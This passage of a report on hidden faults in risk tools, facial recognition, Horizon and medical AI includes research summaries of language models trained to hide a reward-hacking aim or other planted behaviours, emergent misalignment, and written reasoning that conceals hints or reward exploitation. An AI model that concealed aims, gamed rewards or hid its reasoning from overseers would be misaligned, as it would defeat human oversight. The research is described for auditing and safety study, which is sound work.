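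It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act will cover the revived tool. The inspectors think it will, from August 2030, because the developers trained OxRec on past cases. The probation service says OxRec is not AI because it does not go on learning. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) reject that argument, since the Act does not require a system to keep learning, but they find the question harder than either side does. OxRec uses a statistical method from 1972. People chose which factors to include and how to combine them, and the method only estimated the weights. That sounds like ordinary statistics, but computer scientists use the term "machine learning" for some spam filters that work the same way. A swapped formula does the same damage whether or not the tool counts as AI, but the Act's duties on testing and documentation apply only if it does.

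### The dispute over COMPAS

Everyone agrees that the formulas in OxRec were swapped, but people have argued since 2016 about whether COMPAS, the commercial tool that Eric Loomis could not examine, had a fault at all.

In May of that year Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. They had used Florida's public records law to obtain the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, and then looked up who was arrested again within two years. Their data gave these results:

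| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share rated medium or high risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the top two rows. A Black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a White one to have had a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the bottom row was the right test, because a judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. That likelihood was roughly the same for Black and White defendants with high scores.

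Researchers soon proved that no tool could satisfy both sides unless it predicted perfectly or the two groups had the same rate of rearrest. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gave one version of the proof. Let p be the share of a group who are rearrested, PPV the share of those rated high risk who are rearrested, FNR the share of rearrested people whom the tool rated low, and FPR the share of people not rearrested whom it rated high. Then:

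FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If an imperfect tool's high-risk ratings are correct equally often in two groups, and it misses the same share of rearrests in both, a difference in the groups' rearrest rates means that its false positive rates must also differ. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who were rated high risk. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 400 in group B are later rearrested. The tool rates 60% of them high risk, which is 300 people in A and 240 in B. For 60% of its high ratings to be correct in both groups, it must rate 500 people high in A and 400 in B. It therefore gives wrong high ratings to 200 of the 500 people in A who were not rearrested (40%) and 160 of the 600 in B (27%). In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested, so any imperfect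 tool that met Northpointe's standard and missed the same share of rearrests in both groups would have produced a gap of this kind.

The proof shows that someone has to choose which kind of error to equalise, which is a choice about values, but it does not show that COMPAS was fair. The difference in rearrest rates may partly reflect where the police patrol, and a tool that accurately predicts arrest will reproduce that difference in the scores it gives judges.

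Secrecy did little to prolong this part of the argument, because outsiders had the scores and the outcomes, and the mathematics was settled within months. But without the formula, they could not settle how COMPAS arrived at its scores. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants got higher scores than White defendants of the same age, sex and record. In 2020 Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued that this result depended on a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses age. To make the case, they had to reconstruct part of the formula from the scores, and they could not be sure they had it right. The number of inputs was also unclear. Critics had been citing the 137-item questionnaire for almost two years when the company, by then called Equivant, announced in 2018 that the risk score used only six inputs.

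In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein reported a mistake in ProPublica's own work. The journalists had dropped people they could not follow for two years, except those who had already been rearrested. This raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%, though it had little effect on the top two rows of the table. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code, while nobody could check Northpointe's formula in the same way.

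### Facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to compare an image, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a search matched a blurred image of the thief with Williams's old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. By early 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Other cases may have gone unrecorded, since police do not always tell defendants that they used the software.

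Basic police work would have exposed most of the wrong matches. Detectives often treated a match as confirmed once a witness had picked the suspect from a set of photographs. This is weak confirmation because the software selects people who look like the culprit, so a witness may well choose the lookalike. The person who picked out Williams's photograph had seen the theft only on video. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up.

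Official tests also show that some systems are much less accurate for some groups. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone not in the database still returned a match. At one threshold this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

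Police leaders had known about the problem for more than a year. According to documents obtained by the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates, they learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision the following month. Finding and reducing this fault did not require understanding the neural network. The public did not know about it because the people who had the test results kept them private.

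These figures apply to one product at one setting. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019, many had far more false matches for some groups than for others, but a few of the most accurate showed hardly any difference. A police force therefore needs results for the software and threshold it uses.

### Police reports drafted by AI

In 2024 Axon, a leading maker of police body cameras, began selling Draft One, which uses a language model to draft an officer's report from the camera's audio. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs it. Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, and in minor cases it may be the main evidence.

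Language models can misinterpret a recording or invent details. In Heber City, Utah, AI drafted a police report in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any reader would notice that mistake, but a tired officer could easily miss a plausible one, such as a threat attributed to the wrong person.

The dispute is about whether police should keep the AI's first draft. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not save it, and that an Axon product manager had described this as a deliberate choice to spare police and prosecutors having to disclose more material. A reasonable argument for Axon's choice is that police do not keep every earlier version of a report that an officer types, the officer takes responsibility for the signed text, and anyone who doubts it can still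 check the recording.

A recording cannot show whether the officer or the model wrote a sentence in a police report. Suppose a report says that a suspect reached towards his waistband, and the camera was pointing the other way. If the sentence was missing from the model's draft, the officer added it, presumably from memory. If it was in the draft, the model, which at launch worked only from audio, probably made it up, and the officer failed to remove it. A defence lawyer would want to ask different questions in each case. Without saved drafts, a police department also cannot measure how often the model makes mistakes or how often officers correct them.

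Since January 2026, California law has required police departments to state on a report if AI helped write it, and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. This is a small burden, since a draft is a few pages of text. AI report-writing software is popular, but its benefit is less certain. In a randomised trial at the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department, Ian Adams and colleagues found that officers who used Draft One did not finish their reports any faster.

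### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The worst known case of a hidden computer fault in criminal justice involved Horizon, an accounting system that used no AI. The British Post Office began installing it in 1999, and it was built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Post Office branches are run by subpostmasters, who are self-employed and had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on its figures. Some went to prison, and some killed themselves.

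The bugs could be as ordinary as a duplicated transaction. In 2015 a subpostmaster was recording the transfer of £8,000 in cash to another branch when the screen seemed to freeze. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her accounts wrong by £24,000. Fujitsu found that the same bug had affected dozens of other branches since 2010.

English law made faults like this harder to prove. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and easy to exploit. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon needed such evidence, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all of it. The Post Office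 was also the supposed victim, the investigator and usually the prosecutor. When it told a court that nobody else had shown the system to be faulty, earlier convictions seemed to support its case.

The presumption is also poor reasoning about probability, even for a system that usually works. Suppose that in one year Horizon gives the correct balance in 99.9% of 12,000 branches, and that 12 subpostmasters steal. Horizon will show 12 false shortfalls and 12 real ones, so a subpostmaster with a shortfall is as likely to be innocent as guilty. A court needs to know how often the system is wrong in the cases that reach it, which overall reliability does not measure.

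The subpostmasters exposed the fault themselves, with help from journalists at *Computer Weekly*, who published the first accounts in 2009. A group of 555 subpostmasters won a civil case against the Post Office in 2019. The decisive evidence included Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. Some of Fujitsu's engineers had been recording the faults throughout the 20 years it took to prove them in court. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, because hearing the appeals one by one would have taken years.

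The presumption has outlasted the convictions and was still law at the start of 2026. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on replacing it. Restoring the old rule in full would require prosecutors to prove that a phone worked before showing a jury a text message, so the ministry proposed to leave such everyday records out of any reform. In 2021, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had suggested a less burdensome safeguard. Anyone relying on computer evidence would first have to disclose the system's known faults, its audits and the records of changes to it, and would have to prove its reliability only if those documents gave reason for doubt. In the Horizon cases, this would have given the error log to the first defendant who asked. It would have helped much less with OxRec, because nobody had yet found the swapped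 formulas, so there was no known fault to disclose.

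## Whether explanations and inspection reveal faults that tests miss

People have to find a fault before they can disclose it. Rudin and the alignment researchers expect people to find more faults if they can see how a system works, while Konrad and colleagues rely mainly on checks from outside. Researchers can test these positions by planting a fault in a system, giving people an explanation or inspection tools, and counting how often they notice it. Some studies have shown clinicians an explanation beside each prediction, and others have had specialists search a model's training data and internal activity.

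### Clinicians and deliberately biased AI

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial of this kind in the medical journal *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians estimated how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with predictions from an AI model. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three they came from models the researchers had trained to be biased. One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be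 fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw a heatmap of the X-ray, a kind of saliency map. When a biased model based its predictions on age, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in people over 80.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

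| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and heatmaps reduced that loss by about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The true effect of the heatmaps could plausibly lie between 2.7 points worse and 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. But even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have been more accurate without the AI.

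To spot the fault, a clinician had to realise that a bright patch over the bones on the heatmap reflected bone density, that bone density reflected age, and that the model was using age in place of signs of infection. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, and each prediction looked reasonable by itself because old people often get pneumonia. The fault would have been much easier to see across many patients, since a plot of a few thousand predictions against age would have shown a jump at 80 without a heatmap.

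### The objection to explaining single decisions

Two years before the trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, gave reasons to expect such a result. They accept that explanation methods can describe broadly how a model works, but object to using them for individual decisions. According to MIT News's summary of their view, explanations for individual decisions are unreliable or superficial.

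Their main example is a pneumonia heatmap whose brightest area covers part of a lung and the edge of the heart. The model may have responded to cloudiness in the lung, which would be a good reason, or to the shape of the heart, or to some texture no person would notice. The heatmap looks the same in all three cases. A doctor will tend to assume the model responded to what a doctor would have noticed, and may trust it more as a result.

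Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that thorough validation is a more direct way to get the safety that people hope explanations will provide, and they warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Ghassemi has also cited an experiment, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, in which people who could see a model's formula were less likely to catch its obvious mistakes than people who saw the same mistakes from a black box. The participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, so doctors or judges might do better, but the result suggests that users won't necessarily check a formula just because they can read it.

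Ghassemi thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. One approach is to hide doubtful predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a trial in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse. Withholding those predictions removed some of the harm, but more patients who needed treatment then went untreated. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI before, perhaps because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers knew which predictions were inaccurate, whereas a real system has to estimate this and will sometimes hide a correct prediction or display a wrong one.

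### The defence of post hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues think the critics go too far. They agree that a post hoc explanation only approximates what the model does, but argue that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are false in their details. They cite a 2024 trial by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's predictions, because they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

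An AI's explanations may make people too trusting. Hatherley et al. reply that explanations from human colleagues do this too, and that designers can reduce the danger. For example, the software could make doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

The radiology trial does not contradict the Michigan one, because their explanations served different purposes. When a heatmap marks a suspected lesion, a radiologist can look there and check whether one is present, but when it marks the bones in a pneumonia case, a clinician has nothing to confirm and can only wonder why they were highlighted. Heatmaps may therefore help experts catch ordinary mistakes that they could have recognised anyway, but do little to reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations may not reliably detect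 such shortcuts.

Other trials give mixed results:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a saliency map, and the last step was too small to be statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes this among only eight of 51 studies that it rates as having a low risk of bias.
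- In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the false diagnoses that the AI gave them, averaged over several kinds of explanation. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. A box around the suspicious area with a written report did best, but even then 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false.
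- A clinician study covered in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that explanations did help people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

The effect of explanations seems to depend on the user's experience, though not always in the same way. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice. Novices have the most to gain from a good explanation of a correct answer but are the least able to tell when the answer is wrong. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted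 Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the AI's correctness and clinicians' prior views of AI had more consistent effects than whether the AI explained its answers.

### Shortcuts that specialists found

Unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, specialists who study a model for weeks can compare thousands of predictions and change one input at a time. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a research model that used many variables from hospital records to predict which intensive care patients would die. Specialists who examined which variables it relied on found that a visit from a priest was one of the strongest signs of imminent death. Tests on the same hospital's records would not have revealed a problem, because priests there did visit the dying, but the model could fail in a hospital where priests visit everyone.

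During the pandemic, Alex DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and computer-generated images to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They found that the models relied partly on shortcuts such as text markers at the edge of the image. The same methods failed to help the Michigan clinicians. Zech and colleagues had used these methods similarly on pneumonia models, alongside tests at other hospitals.

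Testing in a new place can also expose shortcuts of this kind. Alignment researchers worry about a harder case, in which a model has acquired an aim that ordinary tests do not reveal.

### Anthropic's auditing exercise

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, planted a hidden aim in a language model and asked other researchers to find it. Developers often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate each answer. Reward models make mistakes, and the planted aim was to exploit those mistakes.

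The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models. One supposed quirk was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate did not belong in the dish. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of the quirks, and finally to conceal its aim when asked about it. After this training, the model also exploited the quirks that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores, not just a list of habits.

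Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights (parameters) and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates a network's overlapping internal activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to a single recognisable topic.

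Access helped, but it is unclear from this result how much looking inside the network contributed. All three winning teams also had the training data, which contained documents about the quirks the model was exploiting. Someone could find a suspicious theme by searching those documents, without examining the model's parameters. Companies could give outside auditors access to training data today, without waiting for advances in interpretability research. The sample was also very small, with only four teams and one model.

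### A larger test with AI investigators

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or deferring to users who are wrong. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent replaced the human teams. It could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

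With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had another AI write the openings of many different texts for the model to continue, which could draw out what the model had learned in training. Tools that read or altered internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with stronger training in concealment.

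Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes made a large difference. One model argued against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behavior in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which detected activity related to regulation and criticism of government. With two tools that worked from outside the model, however, it succeeded in 15.

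Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had good evidence but failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found components related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The Michigan clinicians had a similar difficulty with the heatmaps. The agent was a small model from 2025, so a more capable one might do better.

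These results weaken the claim that looking inside a model is the best way to find a hidden aim, but they do not show that outside tests are enough. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than about two points, and the average success rate was 22%. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another exercise in which teams that could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

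### What the 53-point gap measures

Even when inspectors find a problem, they may not be able to correct it. In support of this, Konrad and colleagues cite a 53-point gap between a model's internal activity and its answers, reported in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The model was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model from Alibaba, not a product built for clinics.

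The researchers gave the model 400 short cases and asked it to point out anything that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model identified 65 of these (45.1%) in its answers. The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal activity to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, was 98.2%. The 53-point gap is the difference between these two percentages.

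The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other exaggerates the gap. A fairer comparison is the share of all 400 cases that each classified correctly, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the answers. Some of the remaining difference came from how the researchers scored the answers. They counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor", so an answer that advised a care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider counted as a miss. With a better list, 73% of the hazards counted as detected, and the original gap shrank to 25 points.

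There are also reasons to doubt that the probe's accuracy shows the model had recognised the hazards. Of the 200 cases written by a physician, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages from patients. A probe that could tell only who had written a case would therefore have an AUC of about 83%. The actual probe did much better, but it already scored 96% at the first of the network's 28 layers, where the model has done little processing. It may have largely detected which words a case contained. Naseem cautions that a probe can extract information in ways unrelated to the model's own computations.

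Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by altering the models' internal activity. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model designed to be interpretable by passing information through 33,732 labelled medical concepts.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: concepts related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
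| Steerling: concepts chosen at random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard-related components from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: a strong push towards the activity seen in correct detections | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method did more good than harm, and it left three-quarters of the errors uncorrected. The Steerling result is a problem for supporters of interpretable language models because the labelled concepts, though readable, had so little influence on the model's answers that changing the relevant ones worked no better than changing random ones.

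This supports Konrad and colleagues' view that control is difficult, at least for methods that intervene while a model is running. Retraining might work better, and a hospital could use the probe to flag doubtful cases for a nurse. But for finding faults, the study favours ordinary testing, because the researchers needed physicians' labels to train the probe, and comparing the model's answers with those labels was enough to expose the missed hazards.

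### Bad medical advice and unrelated questions

A test can also miss a fault because it covers the wrong subject. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to write insecure code without telling users the code was insecure made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, where it sometimes recommended violence or declared that AI should rule over people. They called this emergent misalignment.

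A few months later, Edward Turner and colleagues produced a stronger effect by fine-tuning ordinary language models (training them further) on helpful-sounding but harmful answers to health questions. They then asked the models open questions about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and almost all were fluent and coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

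One explanation is that a model can fit poor medical data in two ways. It can learn many separate false medical claims, or it can learn to answer like someone who does not care about the person asking. The second is a simpler change that fits all the examples, and it carries over to other subjects. A company that fine-tuned a model on this data and then tested it only on medical questions might see a fall in accuracy but miss the change in its answers on other subjects.

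In one study, inspection revealed signs of misalignment before a behavioural test did. Researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fine-tuned models on wrong advice in health and other fields and compared their internal activity before and after. They found a component, normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, that became more active in the misaligned models. When they mixed wrong advice with correct advice, as little as 5% wrong data made the component more active, while the behavioural test still recorded no misalignment. This is good evidence that internal signs can appear before outward ones. But the researchers found the component by using their knowledge of which models they had made misaligned, so an auditor who did not know what to look for would have a harder job.

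### Why a model's written reasoning can mislead

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than interpreting the millions of numbers inside the model. But training mostly rewards a correct final answer, whether or not the text before it describes how the model got there. Much of the computation also never appears as words.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in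 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to take the reward in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six sets of tasks, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have seen a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

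Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, because part of the computation then has to happen in the text. If a court uses an agent to summarise case files, the agent's reasoning is still worth keeping and reading because it could reveal that the agent skipped a document, though reasoning that mentions no skipped document would prove little. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested, which limits what anyone can conclude from answers or reasoning that show no faults.

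### Evidence from systems in use

Hardly any of this evidence comes from AI that hospitals, carmakers, police forces or courts are using. The trials of explanations mostly used stored scans or written cases, and participants knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. Basu and colleagues included 200 real patient messages but ran them through models that no clinic had chosen for the job. Chen and colleagues tested commercial models on quiz questions. None of the experiments involved a vehicle or a risk score for a defendant.

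Most of the hidden aims were also planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour through narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, making their models easier to audit than one whose fault developed by accident. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will help find natural ones. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that bad behaviour in a simulation does not show how common it is in practice.

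Limited access partly explains the gap. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods for studying a network's internals need its weights, which the makers of commercial models usually keep secret. A hospital would therefore need the vendor's cooperation to inspect its scan reader, but it could compare the product's answers with later diagnoses on its own. Developers can inspect their own models, as Anthropic did when it examined Claude's internal activity as part of a safety audit. In the three fields, the clearest success of inspection is still the Dutch inspectors' reading of the source code of OxRec, which is not a neural network.

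## How failures and secrecy change confidence in institutions

When a fault comes to light, people may lose trust in the faulty system, in other AI systems, or in the hospital or police force that used it. They may be reacting to the failure, to unfair treatment, or to learning that someone hid the fault. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions one at a time, by asking people what they think of a short story. These experiments are good at isolating a cause, but participants have nothing at stake and answer within minutes, so the results are poor evidence of how long a loss of trust lasts.

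### Distrust of other systems

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on whether learning of one system's failure makes people expect others to fail. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as was true, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky, and the second group rated another person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

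That gap is 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. If someone picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The gap was almost the same in a nationally representative American sample (0.35) and among people who worked in technology (0.34).

This seems to happen because people think algorithms are all alike. Participants rated algorithms that do the same job as more similar to one another than people who do it (5.60 against 4.46). When the researchers told them that the algorithms had little in common and had been trained by different contractors, the gap in expected failures almost disappeared. Knowing more about AI made no difference.

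Longoni and colleagues call it overgeneralising when people lose trust in one AI system because another failed, and for benefit systems that were built separately, it probably is. Generalising is more reasonable when many institutions share the same software. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, so a patient in Ohio who heard that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan had good reason to worry.

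Human oversight also removed the effect. When an algorithm did only a first calculation and a person made the final decision, participants expected no more mistakes than from a person working alone. But human reviewers may not catch errors. Dutch probation officers had the final say over OxRec's scores for seven years and did not notice that the formulas were swapped. An institution could therefore reassure people by mentioning its human reviewers without making its decisions any more accurate.

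### From the software to the institution

In one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants read that an algorithm or a person had failed at monitoring child abuse for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island if that force employed an algorithm or a person. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the force with the algorithm and 4.02 for the force with the person. The difference was 1.13 standard deviations, about three times the effect in the Arkansas story.

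Every participant read about a failure in Pennsylvania, so nobody knows how much they would have trusted a Rhode Island force that used an algorithm if there had been no failure. The 1.5-point gap therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of the failure. Many people may simply dislike the use of software to judge families. In the researchers' own analysis, the expectation that the second system would fail too accounts for only about 0.36 points of the gap.

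Lost trust can also make people avoid a service. In three further experiments, participants said they would be less likely to apply for disability benefits, family benefits or help with a consumer complaint after reading about a failure by an algorithm than by a person. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. Sagona and colleagues cite evidence that people with more trust in the health system are more likely to seek care, even after accounting for income and education.

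Distrust may also make software less accurate. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study in *Nature Health* in which people reported symptoms for a fictional medical case. Those who believed they were writing to an AI chatbot gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. A chatbot that performs well on complete descriptions would do worse on these, and a standard test of the model would not reveal the problem.

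### Judging all AIs by one

In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the comparison version, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing happened. After reading about the sabotage, participants thought worse of the assistant and of others like it. This spillover to other assistants was about as strong when the assistant was a person as when it was a chatbot.

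In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the 684 participants answered questions about AIs or humans in general. This time, one AI's sabotage lowered their opinion of all AIs, but one human's sabotage did not lower their opinion of humanity. They still judged the AI that committed the sabotage less harshly than the human who did.

Deliberate sabotage is very different from misreading a scan, and Manoli and colleagues measured moral opinions, not confidence in an employer. In their experiments, though, a wider category made the difference. Few people think one dishonest clerk is typical of human beings, whereas "AI" covers chatbots, scan readers and driverless cars, and most people have little experience of how these differ.

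### Blame for hospitals and doctors

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis cannot sue the software, so the blame may pass to the hospital. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues tested this in two experiments, published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. The first compared adverse events (injuries caused by medical care rather than the disease) that involved AI, a human doctor, or both. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved and said they were more likely to complain or consider legal action.

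The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one arrangement, the AI did the main work under light supervision. In another, it produced a result that the doctor reviewed or built on. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's. People blamed the hospital least, and were least inclined to complain, when the doctor was most involved. They seem to object partly to a hospital handing over a job they expected a doctor to do.

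Blame for a missed diagnosis also depends on what the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had caught the bleed, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the 73% to about 49%. The effects were smaller in a lung cancer case.

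In another experiment, described by Penn State, 282 people each received one of two versions of a radiology case. The versions differed in how the doctor had worked with the AI, and this affected how liable participants thought the doctor was. These results could lead hospitals to require a second reading by the radiologist mainly to impress juries. A second reading is worthwhile if it catches errors, but a hospital with that motive would have no reason to check whether it does.

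Other research has found the opposite. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which 513 people read about a decision that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a person or company that had made the same decision. In studies of driverless cars, however, people have more often blamed the car than a human driver for the same accident. Whether people blame AI more depends on the kind of harm and on whether the scenario includes an institution that could have prevented it.

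### Less outrage at biased software

The best evidence against a simple link between AI failures and public anger comes from a study of hiring. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, told 804 Americans about a technology company that hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gave female applicants low ratings. Participants were less outraged when the algorithm gave the ratings (61 on a scale of 0 to 100) than when the specialist did (73), a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

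People were less outraged because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference in outrage disappeared. In other experiments, people were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

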